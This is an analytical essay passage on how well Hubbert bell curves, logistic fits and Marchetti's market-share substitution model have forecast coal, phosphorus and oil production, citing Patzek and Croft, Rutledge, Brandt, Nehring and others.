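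Their curve falls by about 2 percent a year after 2011, to about 120 EJ in 2025. Figures that the economist Minqi Li compiled for China in 2017 imply that coal contained an average of about 21 megajoules per kilogram. At 20 to 21 megajoules per kilogram, the 9.1 Gt of coal mined worldwide in 2025 contained 180 to 190 EJ, about 50 percent more than the forecast. Even at 18 megajoules per kilogram, output would have exceeded the forecast peak.

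The excess came largely from countries whose peaks Patzek and Croft had forecast for 2011 or 2012, so the two regions they omitted cannot explain the error. China produced 4.71 Gt in 2025 and India about 1.1 Gt, both close to record levels, and Indonesia set its record in 2024. Their curves fit the data very closely, with an r² of 0.998 for China's cumulative output, but cumulative totals are easy to fit.

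For a few years the forecast looked more accurate than it does now. Resilience's *Peak coal this year?* (2011) predicted that a peak would be evident by 2015, and certainly by 2020. China's output did fall from 3.97 Gt in 2013 to 3.52 Gt in 2017, and Li wrote that it might have peaked. Then shortages in 2021 led the Chinese and Indian governments to expand mining for energy security, and by 2025 China was producing a third more than in 2017. Patzek and Croft's argument required mines to be independent, which they are not when they respond to the same government order.

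### British coal

The record of British coal production is much closer to complete. Production peaked at 287 million tonnes in 1913, according to *Peak Oil's Ancestor* (Cassandra's Legacy, 2013). In 2025 it was 120,000 tonnes, all from deep mines, according to *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026).

The economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that deeper mining would make British coal too expensive within a century. He assumed that consumption would keep growing by 3.5 percent a year. A Royal Commission then spent five years surveying the coal and published its estimate of the recoverable amount in 1871. The Commission counted seams as thin as one foot and as deep as 4,000 feet. Britain has mined 18 percent of what the Commission thought recoverable.

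In *Projections for Ultimate Coal Production from Production Histories*, Rutledge (2009) calculated what a logistic fit to Britain's cumulative coal production would have given at each date. By 1900 it would have given an ultimate recovery of 28 Gt, about three times what Britain had mined by then. Later fits stayed within 10 percent of that figure. Patzek and Croft's total for Britain, 753 EJ, is also equivalent to about 28 Gt of bituminous coal.

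This is the best result for the method on any resource, and it beat the geologists by a wide margin. A forecaster in 1900 would have had a harder task than Rutledge, who had the whole record when he chose which curve to fit. In *Outlook for Long-Term Fossil-Fuel CO2 Emissions* (Rutledge, 2011), he explains that he chose the logistic for British coal because it fitted better than the cumulative normal, a similar S-curve that he used for US oil. *Hubbert's Peak, The Coal Question, and Climate Change* (Rutledge, 2008) reported a wider spread for the British fits, 26 percent from 1905 on.

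He found a similar pattern in three other regions that had apparently mined 99 percent of the coal they ever would. In all three, the early reserve estimates were too high and the fits were more accurate, but production could peak long before or long after the midpoint.

| Region | Total production, Gt | Share already mined in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 28 | 43% |
| Pennsylvania anthracite | 5 | 51% |
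| Japan and South Korea | 4 | 65% |
| France and Belgium | 7 | 78% |

A forecaster who knew that Britain would mine 28 Gt in total, and who assumed that production peaks when half the coal is mined, would have put the peak in the early 1920s, about eight years too late. In France and Belgium, the same rule would have put the peak far too early. Rutledge therefore declined to name a peak year for world coal.

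Choosing regions that have finished mining also favours the method, because it excludes regions where mining resumed. In the western United States, coal production peaked in 1918 and then declined, since the railways could not carry much of it to customers. Production rose sharply after 1970, when a clean air law encouraged power stations to burn low-sulphur coal, and Congress deregulated the railways in 1980. A curve fitted in 1960 would have given a total far below the 45 Gt from Rutledge's later fit.

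### Exhaustion or lost demand

Britain still has 3.8 Gt of economically recoverable coal, according to the government's 2024 estimate, enough to raise its total production to date by about 14 percent. Peter McCabe, a geologist at Australia's national research agency, argued in ENN's *Is Peak Oil Almost Here?* that production fell because demand gradually disappeared as gas and oil replaced coal.

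This explains the later decline but not the peak. Britain exported 31 percent of its output in 1913 and so burned about 200 million tonnes at home. Home demand then rose further and peaked in 1956, at 221 million tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (2024). Output peaked 43 years earlier, in 1913, because the mines lost their foreign customers.

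Depletion contributed to that loss. According to Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011), output had grown since 1865 because mine owners increased their workforce from 315,000 to 1.13 million. Over the same period, output per hour of labour fell from about 0.14 to 0.11 tons as miners worked deeper and thinner seams. Better equipment could have offset some of this decline, but machines cut only 8.5 percent of British coal in 1913, and German mines overtook British ones in productivity. After the First World War, Germany also delivered free coal to France and Italy as reparations. In the last quarter of 1925, British mines raised 73 percent of their coal at a loss.

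After 1956 Britain replaced coal with other fuels. The Clean Air Act restricted smoke, the railways gave up steam, and North Sea gas replaced the gas that towns had made from coal. In the 1990s power companies switched to gas, and coal's share of electricity fell from 65 to 32 percent. A carbon tax, the growth of renewables and a government deadline then ended coal-fired power, and the last station closed in September 2024. British mines also lost sales to cheaper imports, which supplied 59 percent of the coal Britain burned in 2010.

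Rutledge replied to McCabe that a limit counts as a limit whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how much carbon dioxide coal will release, provided that the limit holds. But a limit set by demand can move quickly when prices or policies change, as happened in the western United States and China. Rutledge also wanted a forecast that assumed nothing about climate policy or alternative energy, and he used it to argue that the world had only decades to develop alternatives. The British record, however, already reflects clean air laws and the switch to gas, so it cannot show how much coal a country would mine without them.

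Rutledge's world forecast applied the same approach to 14 regions and in 2011 put ultimate production at 680 Gt, about 60 percent of reserves plus past production. The forecast is weakest for China, whose ultimate production he put at 117 Gt in 2009 and 139 Gt in 2011. China had mined about 116 Gt by the end of 2025, based on Li's cumulative figure for 2017 plus output since then, and it will pass 139 Gt in about 2030 unless output drops steeply. The world has mined about 65 percent of the 680 Gt. On a logistic curve, production at that point would be 9 percent below its peak, but it is close to a record. Rutledge expected the world to reach 90 percent of the total in about 2067, but at the 2025 rate it will do so in the mid-2040s.

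World coal may nevertheless be near a peak. The IEA's *Global coal demand has reached a plateau and may well decline slightly* (2025) forecasts a small fall in demand by 2030 because of competition from renewables, gas and nuclear power. The agency expects production to dip by 0.7 percent in 2026, partly because China shut more than 100 mines after a fatal accident in May, and to recover slightly in 2027. Large stocks at mines and power stations have also reduced the incentive to mine more, whereas a shortage would increase it. If 2025 turns out to be the peak, a symmetric Hubbert curve will imply an ultimate recovery of about 880 Gt, twice the 440 Gt mined by then. As with oil, the curve would look the same whether production fell because coal was running out or because customers were switching to solar power.

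### Phosphorus

Crops cannot grow without phosphorus, and most of the phosphorus in fertiliser comes from phosphate rock. In 2009, just after the price of the rock had risen from about $50 to $350 a tonne in 14 months, Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White forecast that its production would peak in about 2034. According to *Peak phosphorus*, a page on SSWM, a sanitation and water management website, they added the 2,358 million tonnes of phosphorus in known reserves to what the world had already mined, which gave 3,212 million tonnes as the total that could ever be mined. They then used least squares to fit a Gaussian curve with that area to past production. The curve peaked at 28 million tonnes of phosphorus a year.

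The ceiling included only past production and current reserves, so it allowed for no reserve growth. A year later the International Fertilizer Development Center, a research organisation, estimated world reserves at 60,000 million tonnes of rock, up from the US Geological Survey's 16,000 million. The figure for Morocco rose from 5,600 million to 51,000 million tonnes, which accounts for the entire increase. The Survey largely adopted the new figures. Steven Van Kauwenbergh, who produced the estimate, told The Western Producer, a Canadian farm newspaper, that the information was not new but that nobody had brought it into the literature before.

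If the rock is about 13 percent phosphorus, the new reserves raise the ceiling on total production to about 8,700 million tonnes, 2.7 times the original. How far this moves the peak depends on demand. On a logistic curve with the same early growth, the peak comes only 28 years later, in the early 2060s, but production has to reach 75 million tonnes of phosphorus a year. If production instead levels off at 28 million tonnes a year, the peak of the 2009 curve, the world doesn't mine half of the total until about 2130.

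Cordell and White (2011), in *Peak Phosphorus*, replied that the new Moroccan figure was preliminary and highly uncertain. It relied on studies from 1989 and 1998 that had extrapolated from rock and soil samples. They also objected to estimating how long reserves will last by dividing them by current consumption. With the new figure, this gave 300 to 400 years, while most earlier estimates lay between 60 and 130. They argued that demand will grow, and that supply will become difficult well before the last tonne is mined because companies mine the best rock first.

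These are fair objections to the 300-year figure, but doubts about the data apply equally to the 2009 forecast. Cordell and White themselves note that China's reported reserves doubled when it joined the World Trade Organization, and that the world total fell from 18,000 to 15,000 million tonnes between 2007 and 2008, mostly because China changed its figure again. A ceiling based on such numbers was too uncertain to support a peak date as precise as 2034. Their broader concern, that the remaining rock is getting worse and more expensive to mine, doesn't depend on the curve.

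In an earlier forecast, from 2007, Patrick Déry and Bart Anderson used Hubbert linearization and concluded that US and world phosphate production had peaked in about 1989. They had mistaken a fall in demand for exhaustion. World production fell after 1989 because the Soviet Union collapsed and western European farmers bought less fertiliser, and it later rose past its 1989 level.

*Extrapolating phosphorus production to estimate resource reserves* computed confidence intervals for curves fitted to different amounts of data, and found that the method could not reliably predict either the total or the peak year for phosphate rock. It also suggests that the Hubbert curve's earlier successes came from resources with alternatives. British coal fits this explanation, since customers could switch to foreign coal, oil and gas, and production fell while coal remained in the ground. Farmers can recycle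 phosphorus from manure and sewage, but no other element can replace it. As good rock gets scarcer, they would probably pay more for poorer rock, and production could stay high long after a symmetric curve had turned down.

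## Tests of the bell curve on many producing regions

Supporters of the Hubbert curve usually cite places where it worked, such as the British coalfields or the lower 48 states before tight oil. Adam Brandt, an energy researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, tested it on as many oil regions as he could find records for. In *Testing Hubbert* (2006), he fitted six curves to 139 regions, from US states to continents. The bell was most often the best fit when he compared only symmetric curves. When he let the decline differ from the rise, the symmetric bell fit best in only 5 of 74 regions.

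### Six shapes for 139 regions

The records start as early as 1859 and end in 2004. Many of them overlap, so the test contains fewer than 139 independent cases. Texas oil, for example, also counts towards the totals for the lower 48, the Americas and the world.

Brandt used three symmetric shapes, each with three adjustable numbers:

- The bell is a Gaussian curve, P = Pm × e^(−(t − tm)²/2σ²), where Pm is the peak, tm its year and σ the width. It is very similar to Hubbert's logistic bell.
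- The triangle rises along a straight line and falls along another of the same steepness.
- The spike grows by a constant percentage each year and then shrinks by the same percentage.

Each shape also has an asymmetric version, in which a fourth number lets the decline be faster or slower than the rise.

A curve with four adjustable numbers nearly always fits better than one with three, so Brandt compared them with a corrected version of Akaike's information criterion, which adds a penalty for each extra number:

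AICc = N ln(SSE/N) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(N − K − 1)

N is the number of years, K the number of adjustable numbers and SSE the sum of the squared errors. The best curve is the one with the lowest score. In a 100-year record, a fourth adjustable number lowers the score only if it cuts the squared errors by about 2 percent. The gap between two scores also gives the probability that the better curve is the right one of the two. Brandt called the evidence strong when this probability exceeded 99 percent, which takes a gap of about 9 points. Otherwise he also inspected the errors by eye. For Hungary, the bell had an 80 percent chance of being right against the triangle, and he chose the bell but conceded that others might not.

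The 99 percent is less meaningful than it seems because the formula treats each year's error as independent, whereas production tends to stay above or below a fitted curve for years at a time. Brandt (2009) notes in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply* that Hubbert fits to US production have this problem, as do fits of many other simple curves.

He excluded 16 regions because no curve with a single peak made sense for them. Ohio and Illinois each had peaks decades apart, and Iraq's output was chaotic. Those 16 supplied only about 3 percent of the world's oil in 2004. He kept six doubtful regions, including Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the former Soviet Union, and counting them with the excluded 16 raises the share to 36 percent. The table shows the number of remaining regions that each shape fitted best.

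| Shape | Symmetric shapes only | All six shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 59 | 5 |
| Triangle | 26 | 6 |
| Spike | 26 | 7 |
| Asymmetric bell | – | 14 |
| Asymmetric triangle | – | 10 |
| Asymmetric spike | – | 25 |
| Undecided | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 123 | 74 |

The second comparison omits 49 regions, among them the United Kingdom and Norway, where production had not declined for long enough to show how fast it would fall. In either version, the spike did best in 32 of the 74 regions and the bell in 19. Brandt judged that production in 40 to 50 regions had a noticeably sharper peak than a bell curve has, which helps to explain the spike's success.

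The best-fitting model was often only slightly better than the others, and a triangle fits US production about as well as a bell curve does. Brandt remarks that Hubbert would probably have received the same praise if he had drawn his forecast with straight lines.

### Faster up than down

In the median region, production rose by 7.8 percent a year and fell by 2.6 percent. At those rates, output doubles every 9 years on the way up and halves every 27 years on the way down. The rise was faster than the decline in 67 of the 74 regions. Weighting the regions by production gives a rise of about 6 percent a year and a decline of about 2 percent. The United States was more symmetric than most regions, with a gap of 2.4 percentage points between the two rates, compared with a median gap of 5.2. Hubbert's most famous forecast was therefore for a country that suited his method.

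Part of the gap probably arises because the records stop before the decline is over. On a bell curve, production changes by a smaller percentage each year near the peak than far from it. For example, if the record of a symmetric logistic curve with r = 0.07 covers 60 years before the peak and 20 years after it, production rises by an average of 4.7 percent a year and then falls by an average of 2.3 percent a year.

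A study by the consultancy PFC Energy also suggests less asymmetry. It found that 18 countries past their peak had extracted an average of 54 percent of their estimated ultimate recovery when decline began, and most had extracted between 40 and 60 percent. The average is close to Hubbert's halfway point, but it falls when estimates of ultimate recovery rise. A 10 percent increase would lower it to 49 percent.

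Brandt expected that at least a few of the declines in his sample would be temporary. In 2004, the lower 48 states and Texas were both producing well below their peaks, but they have since surpassed them. Still, his results are good evidence against the common fear that regional production will collapse faster than it grew.

He did not test forecasts, and asymmetric curves are harder to forecast with because there is no decline to measure before the peak. He therefore recommended keeping the symmetric curve for prediction, perhaps with a slightly gentler decline. The extra flexibility did little to help one British forecast. In 1993 Hammond and Mackay fitted an asymmetric curve, P = A × t^n × e^(−αt), to UK production and predicted 15 to 70 million tonnes of oil for 2000. Actual output was more than 130 million tonnes, above even the peak of their curve. The Piper Alpha platform disaster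 of 1988 had temporarily cut North Sea production, and the fitted curve extended that dip as if it were the final decline.

### Why production might follow a bell

Hubbert never justified his choice of the logistic curve in detail, and later writers proposed several reasons for it. Laherrère applied Patzek and Croft's argument from the central limit theorem to the more than 20,000 oil producers in the lower 48 states. Brandt objects, as with coal mines, that oil producers are not independent of one another.

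If the irregularities of separate fields cancelled out, the bell curve should fit large regions better than small ones, and Brandt's data allow a direct test of this. He divided the typical error of each fit by the region's average production, to compare regions as different in size as Arizona and Asia. A region's cumulative production explained only 4 percent of the differences in this relative error, and its area only 1 percent. One reason may be that a few fields dominate even a very large region. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, estimated that about 100 fields account for up to half of world production.

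In 2000, Roger Bentley and colleagues offered a better argument, which doesn't require producers to be independent. They showed that triangular production curves for individual fields add up to a bell if companies find the largest fields first. Companies generally find the big fields early, but the argument also assumes that old fields don't grow much after discovery.

Another explanation starts from falling returns to effort. Bardi (2005), in *The mineral economy*, simulated islanders who live on tins of food buried in the sand. The chance that a search succeeds is

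p = k(N − n)/N

where N is the original number of tins, n the number already found and k the searchers' skill. Islanders who find enough food have children, who join the search, and those who run out starve. Starting with one islander and 32,000 tins, the population grew to a few hundred, and the number of tins found per round rose and fell in a bell shape. In almost every run some tins were still in the sand when the last islander died.

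The production curve was nearly symmetric when each islander made a fixed number of searches per round. Bardi compares this case with a region whose customers can buy oil elsewhere once local wells decline. When islanders searched harder to keep up their supply, or got better at searching, they recovered more tins, but production fell more steeply than it had risen.

In Bardi's simulation, better technology can make production fall faster than it rose, but in Brandt's regions production generally fell more slowly than it rose. This is probably because better technology in the simulation only empties a fixed store sooner, whereas in real oil regions it has also increased the amount that companies can recover. The simulation might still be right about the world as a whole, which cannot import oil, but no data exist yet to test that.

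Bardi also describes a simpler version, which he and Alessandro Lavacchi later developed. It is the classic model of foxes and rabbits, except that the rabbits don't breed. With R for the oil left and C for the industry's equipment, it reads

dR/dt = −aRC

dC/dt = bRC − cC

Production is aRC, where R is the oil left in the ground and C is the amount of equipment. New equipment is added in proportion to production, at a rate set by b, and equipment wears out at the rate c. If nothing wears out, equipment grows in proportion to the oil extracted so far, and the equations reduce to Hubbert's logistic. With wear, production declines more slowly than it rose. For example, if 10 percent of the equipment wears out each year and production at first grows by 10 percent a year, production eventually falls by about 6 percent a year, and a fifth of the oil stays in the ground. The slower decline agrees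 with the direction of Brandt's results, and the model needs only one more assumption than Hubbert's curve.

Mohr and Evans, in *Peak Oil* (2008), simulated exploration and drilling in more detail. In their model, the share of the undiscovered oil that companies find each year depends on the fraction still undiscovered multiplied by a technology factor that rises from 0 to 1. Each year's discoveries form one reservoir. Companies drill more wells there as they extract more oil, and each well's output declines exponentially. The reservoirs' combined production follows nearly a Hubbert bell curve, but it rises about 2 percentage points a year faster than it declines.

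Mohr and Evans concluded that their simulation validated Hubbert's model. The simulated curve matched world production well until the oil crisis of 1979 but could not reproduce the slower growth that followed, so they had to replace it with polynomials after 1979 and rejoin the original curve at a later date. The simulation does not include prices or producers who hold oil back. It therefore gives good reason to expect a bell curve if companies drill every discovery promptly, which has not been true of the world since the 1970s.

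Models that don't assume a bell shape, including some built purely on economics, also produce a rounded peak. In most of them, the cheap oil runs down, costs rise and investment falls. This easily explains why the output of any well-defined kind of oil rises and then declines, but not why it should peak at the halfway point.

### Estimates of ultimate recovery

Brandt examined the shape of production but not how much oil there is. In a 2009 report for the UK Energy Research Centre's review, Sorrell and Speirs tested whether curve fitting gives consistent estimates of that amount. They applied three techniques to data from a number of regions: Hubbert linearization, extending the curve of cumulative discoveries over time, and plotting discoveries against exploration effort, known as a creaming curve. They then varied the formula, the length of the record and the number of curves. Each choice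 could change the estimate, and they concluded that the results raised concerns about reliability.

Earlier work found that curves with very different totals can fit the same production record almost equally well. In 1981 the statistician John Wiorkowski fitted two flexible S-curves to cumulative US oil production. The fits were almost equally good, but one gave an ultimate recovery of 445 Gb and the other 235 Gb. Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann later fitted logistic curves to US production up to 1988. Although their data extended eighteen years past the peak, raising the assumed total from 160 to 250 Gb changed the adjusted R² only from 0.9880 to 0.9909.

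Logistic curves fitted to short production records estimate total recoverable oil much less accurately than those fitted to long records. Caithamer (2007) fitted a logistic curve to world production before 1970 without setting an upper limit on total production, and the best fit implied a total of about 2.6 million billion barrels, nearly a thousand times the US Geological Survey's estimate.

Sorrell and Speirs did not want to abandon curve fitting, which they expected to become more reliable as exploration matures. They advised analysts to work with the smallest regions possible, treat onshore and offshore fields separately, allow for reserve growth and compare several techniques.

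### Two mature basins

The Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico and the San Joaquin Valley in California should have been easy to forecast, because companies had explored both thoroughly by 1960 and discoveries were long past their peak. The two basins supplied 29 percent of US oil in 2000. Richard Nehring, a petroleum resource analyst, had made forecasts with Hubbert's methods in the 1970s and 1980s and found them too low. In his 2006 *Oil & Gas Journal* article, *Post-Hubbert challenge is to find new methods to predict production, EUR*, he tested the method on these basins by comparing eight forecasts, based on data to 1964 and to 1982, with what happened.

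Six of the forecasts used data from before the basin's peak, which came in 1974 in the Permian and in 1985 in the San Joaquin Valley. None of the six predicted the peak, and five implied that it had already passed. All eight forecasts overstated the decline. The best two gave 52.5 percent of actual production in 2000, and three gave less than 20 percent, including one that was too low by a factor of about ten.

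The forecasts failed because old fields kept growing. The Permian's total discoveries rose by 17.7 Gb between 1964 and 2000, and 83 percent of that came from fields found by 1950. In the San Joaquin Valley the share was 98 percent. Half of the forecasts included a standard correction for growth in recent discoveries, which made them more accurate. But the correction allowed for only 2.2 Gb of growth in the older Permian fields, which actually grew by 14.6 Gb.

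This growth also undermined the link between discovery and production that Hubbert had relied on in 1959 and 1962. When analysts credit the growth to the year a field was discovered, the peak in discoveries moves earlier, while the extra oil moves the peak in production later. In these two basins the delay between the peaks lengthened to between 40 and 80 years, which is far too long to be useful for forecasting.

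Nehring accepts that the method would have done fairly well if he had counted only conventional oil and excluded all the growth from newer techniques, but argues that this "only saves the method by destroying its relevance", because those techniques had become the main source of new reserves in the Western Hemisphere. The defence is also weaker for the Permian Basin than for the San Joaquin Valley. Most of the extra oil in the San Joaquin Valley was heavy oil extracted with steam, which common definitions of conventional oil exclude. Much of the Permian growth came from drilling more wells between existing ones and from better water flooding, which those definitions include.

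Two basins are a small sample, and Nehring chose them himself. But forecasts for the lower 48 and the world erred in the same direction, so it is unlikely that he picked two exceptions. He also expected that as recovery grows, the peaks will turn out to have come at a smaller share of total production. When the Permian peaked in 1974, it had produced 49.6 percent of the oil known by 2004, close to the half that the rule predicts, but that share falls to 36 percent if the basin eventually yields 50 Gb. Tight oil has since raised the Permian's output well above the 1974 peak.

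### Forty-five models and no peak year

In *Review of mathematical models of future oil supply*, Brandt (2010) classified 45 models from the previous century by their scale, their complexity, how closely they represent the finding and extraction of oil, and whether they emphasise physical or economic factors. He found that no type had proved best for forecasting and that the models had forecast world production poorly. Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt's "Review of Mathematical Models"* (2010) quotes his conclusion that there is "no scientific justification" for using any of them to name a peak year.

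More complicated models do not avoid this problem. Brandt judges that databases of individual fields and projects can give useful forecasts for three to five years, because companies have already planned the new wells. Forecasts over decades depend on hundreds of assumptions about fields that nobody has found. In 1990, a detailed simulation by Davidsen, Sterman and colleagues closely reproduced the history of US oil demand, but it predicted large-scale production of synthetic fuels by 2000, which did not happen.

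Brandt thinks simple curves can identify the decade of a peak, provided that the estimate of total recoverable oil is right and no great shock occurs. His main example is the United States. Seven forecasts from the 1950s, including Hubbert's, put the peak between 1960 and 1973. Eugene Ayres forecast a peak in 1968–70 from a total of 200 Gb three years before Hubbert did, and analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a curve that peaked in 1970 one month before Hubbert's talk. Every forecast that included a total used 200 Gb or less, well below what the country has since produced, but the error hardly affected the dates.

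Both conditions are hard to meet for the world as a whole. Sorrell and Speirs calculated that each additional billion barrels delays a logistic world peak by 4.7 days, so 1,000 billion barrels delay it by about 13 years. The estimates of conventional oil that they reviewed ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. By varying the total and the rates of growth and decline, they got peaks from 2009 to 2031. The oil crises of the 1970s were shocks of the kind that Brandt's second condition excludes.

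The models may be more useful for ruling out high production in the distant future. Brandt argues that conventional output of 50 Gb a year in 2100 is extremely unlikely on any reasonable estimate of the total. A rough calculation supports him. If production climbed steadily from about 35 Gb in 2025 to 50 Gb in 2100, the world would extract almost 3,200 Gb over that period. Adding the roughly 1,740 Gb already extracted brings the total to more than 4,900 Gb before any decline, which is above the highest estimate in the range.

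This argument needs only an estimate of the total, not a bell shape, and it fails if the estimate is too low. Hubbert's 1956 curve for the world, read as an upper bound, would have ruled out production levels that the world passed ten years later. Sorrell and Speirs found that estimates of the world's conventional oil had been rising for fifty years, with little sign that the increase was ending. A forecaster therefore gets a safer upper bound from the highest credible estimate of the total than from a curve fitted to past production.

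## How Marchetti and Nakicenovic's logistic substitution model works

Forecasts of oil and coal production depended on estimates of the total that would ever be produced, most of which were wrong, but market shares can be forecast without such estimates. Marchetti proposed forecasting energy use through market shares in a lecture in Moscow in November 1974. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) treated wood, coal, oil and gas as products competing for one market, like brands of soap or processes for making steel. He used only each source's past share of total energy use, without figures for reserves or prices.

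### From two competitors to many

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric had found in 1970 that when a new product replaces an old one, the new product's share usually follows a logistic curve all the way to 100 percent. With two competitors, the shares always add up to 100 percent, because if the new product's log-odds rise along a straight line, the old product's fall along the mirror image of that line.

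With three or more competitors, separate logistic curves almost never add up to 100 percent. Marchetti therefore let one source at a time depart from its curve and calculated its share as 100 percent minus the others' shares. He chose the oldest source still growing, a rule he summed up as "first in, first out". Each source's share thus grows along a rising line on the log-odds plot, saturates while it is calculated as the remainder, and then declines along a falling line.

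Marchetti and Nakicenovic turned the rule into a computer program. It works as follows.

1. List the sources in the order in which they entered the market. For each, pick a period in which its log-odds follow a straight line, and fit r(t − m) to them. A declining source has a negative r.
2. Find the oldest source whose share is still rising.
3. Calculate every other source's share from its own line, and give the oldest growing source the remainder.
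4. Calculate the log-odds, y, of that remainder for each year. They rise, level off when the share peaks, and then fall.
5. Once they are falling, follow the ratio of their curvature to their slope, y″/y′. It shrinks as the path straightens, and grows again when newer sources cut into the remainder. Saturation ends in the year when the ratio is smallest.
6. From that year on, let the source decline along a straight line with the height and slope that its log-odds had reached.
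7. Give the remainder to the next-oldest source and repeat from step 3, until the newest source holds it or the forecast period ends.

The test in step 5 has no theory behind it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic adopted it because it matched a number of past substitutions.

### A worked example

Suppose three sources each have a rate of 0.05 a year, which implies a time constant of 92 years. Source A has 50 percent of the market in year 0 and is declining, so its share is 1/(1 + e^(0.05t)). Source C is growing and reaches 50 percent in year 60, so its share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.05(t − 60))). Source B entered between A and C and has the rest of the market.

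| Year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| 30 | 18% | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 12% | 61% | 27% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

If B had kept rising along its line at the same rate, it would have reached 94 percent in year 60, and the three shares would have added up to 149 percent. Instead it peaks at 64 percent in year 30. The height of this peak depends only on the number of years between the 50 percent dates of A and C, not on B's growth rate. With 40 years between those dates, B would peak at 46 percent, and with 80 years, at 76 percent.

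B's saturation can end only if the example has a fourth source, because with three the ratio in step 5 never stops shrinking. If source D grows at the same rate and reaches 50 percent in year 120, the ratio is smallest in about year 60, when B has 41 percent and its log-odds are falling by 0.052 a year. From then on, B's log-odds keep falling at that rate and C becomes the remainder, so its share is whatever the other sources leave. C peaks at about 68 percent near year 87. If B were still the remainder, its share would reach zero just before year 90 and then turn negative.

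The model assumes that a source already in decline follows a fixed line whatever the newcomers do, so a faster-growing newcomer can take its extra share only from the source that holds the remainder. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried a slow and a fast growth rate for nuclear power, they reported that fuels already in decline were insensitive to the difference, and called this result "very refreshing, if unexpected". Because the result follows from the model's assumption, it is not evidence about whether a real coal industry would lose sales to nuclear power.

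### Three hundred fits

Marchetti and Nakicenovic produced about 300 examples from 60 databases, covering the world, single countries or groups of countries, and parts of energy systems such as electricity generation. They reported that the fit was consistently good, and they chose which examples to print mainly for teaching.

The 300 cases are a lot of evidence that shares changed smoothly, but they are far from independent. The report analyses France and Britain once with national data and again with OECD data, and it treats several markets both with and without wood. Fitting also involved judgment. For British gas, whose share rose from 1 percent in 1968 to 10 percent in 1970, Marchetti and Nakicenovic used only the years after 1969 because they expected slower growth later. French shares departed from the trend during the Second World War, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggested that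 everything would fit again if one removed the five years of occupation.

Modelers also have to choose which energy sources to treat as separate competitors. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, counted oil and gas as one source, because companies find and extract them in similar ways, and got a more regular pattern from data up to 1974 than Marchetti had. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, instead combined oil with coal, because both are dirtier than gas. If oil and gas each follow a logistic curve, their sum generally does not, so at most one of these groupings can be exactly right, and a good fit does not show which one.

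### A fixed time constant

The study claims that every energy system has its own fairly stable time constant. Marchetti and Nakicenovic put the world's at about 100 years and found that coal, oil and gas had all grown at almost the same rate. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock", since wars, depressions and price changes had disturbed the shares only briefly.

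At that pace, a new source with 1 percent of the world market reaches only 3 percent after 25 years and 9 percent after 50. Marchetti and Nakicenovic concluded that a new source posed little threat to established fuels for half a century. Market shares shifted faster in smaller systems, with a time constant of about 50 years for France and about 25 for oil in West Germany.

These figures describe the slope of a fitted line, which can differ from the time a source actually took. Oil stayed at about 1 percent of the German market for half a century, rose to 3 percent in the 1930s and grew rapidly only after 1945, so its climb from 1 percent to dominance took far longer than 25 years. The constant for the world is based on three sources, of which only coal had ever supplied half of all energy. Oil had 43 percent in 1971 and gas 22 percent, so their times to reach 50 percent were extrapolated.

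Marchetti and Nakicenovic used the time constant mainly to guess the growth rate of energy sources too new to fit a curve to. They warned that such sources often grow faster at first than they will later. Outside money pays for a new technology at first, as an "investment in faith", and growth slows once the industry has to support itself. The slowdown usually comes at 2 or 3 percent of the market, but natural gas kept its early pace up to 10 percent, perhaps because it could use existing pipes. If no slowdown has appeared yet, the forecaster should suspect that one is coming.

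They also warned that the model cannot predict a new energy source, so someone has to add it by hand, with a starting date and a growth rate. For nuclear power, which had about 2 percent of the market in 1977, they had a starting point but no reliable growth rate, and they called this the weakest point of their projections for the next 50 years. They described those projections as exploratory and said their real task was to find order in the past.

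### The test on data for 1900 to 1920

Marchetti's 1975 paper included a small hold-out test. He drew trend lines from US data for the 1930s (the text says 1930 to 1935, the chart 1930 to 1940) and calculated oil's share up to 1970 as the remainder after the other fuels. His results matched the statistics to within 1 percent. He concluded that oil's contribution in 1965 had been settled 30 years earlier.

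In a harder test in their 1979 study, Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted the lines for world energy only to data for 1900 to 1920 and compared the resulting curves with the whole record. They found very close agreement. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas at the end of the period, 50 years after the last data used. Those 50 years included a depression and a world war.

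This is a good result for a 50-year projection. Coal fell from about three quarters of world energy in 1920 to about a third in 1971, and gas rose from 2 percent to 22. A forecaster who had assumed constant shares would have missed gas by 20 points and coal by about 40. Still, the 7-point error for gas is about a third of its actual share. Because projected and actual shares both add up to 100 percent, the errors for the other fuels must have totaled about 7 points in the opposite direction.

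The test was also easier than a real forecast made in 1920 would have been. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose the window in the 1970s, when they could see the whole record. They report only one window for the world, and it ends just after gas's share had become large enough to fit a curve to. A window that closed before gas entered the market would have left out a fuel that later supplied more than a fifth of the world's energy. They held back the later data when they estimated the slopes, but not when they designed the method. They had worked out the rules for saturation from substitutions they already knew, and no forecaster in 1920 had those rules.

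Marchetti and Nakicenovic's warning about early growth applies here too. Gas had reached only a 2 percent share by 1920, the level at which they expected growth rates to change, and the projection was least accurate for gas.

Forecasting shares avoids much of what made energy use hard to forecast in the twentieth century. A recession that cuts the use of every fuel by a tenth leaves all the shares unchanged. In Germany, two world wars, a depression and partition had large effects on total energy use but little effect on shares, because they disrupted all the fuels together. To get tonnes or barrels, the forecaster has to multiply each share by a separate forecast of total demand. World energy use grew by about 2.2 percent a year up to the Second World War, a rate at which it triples in 50 years. Coal's share more than halved between 1920 and 1971, but if total energy use grew at that rate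 throughout, the world burned about a third more coal in 1971 than in 1920.

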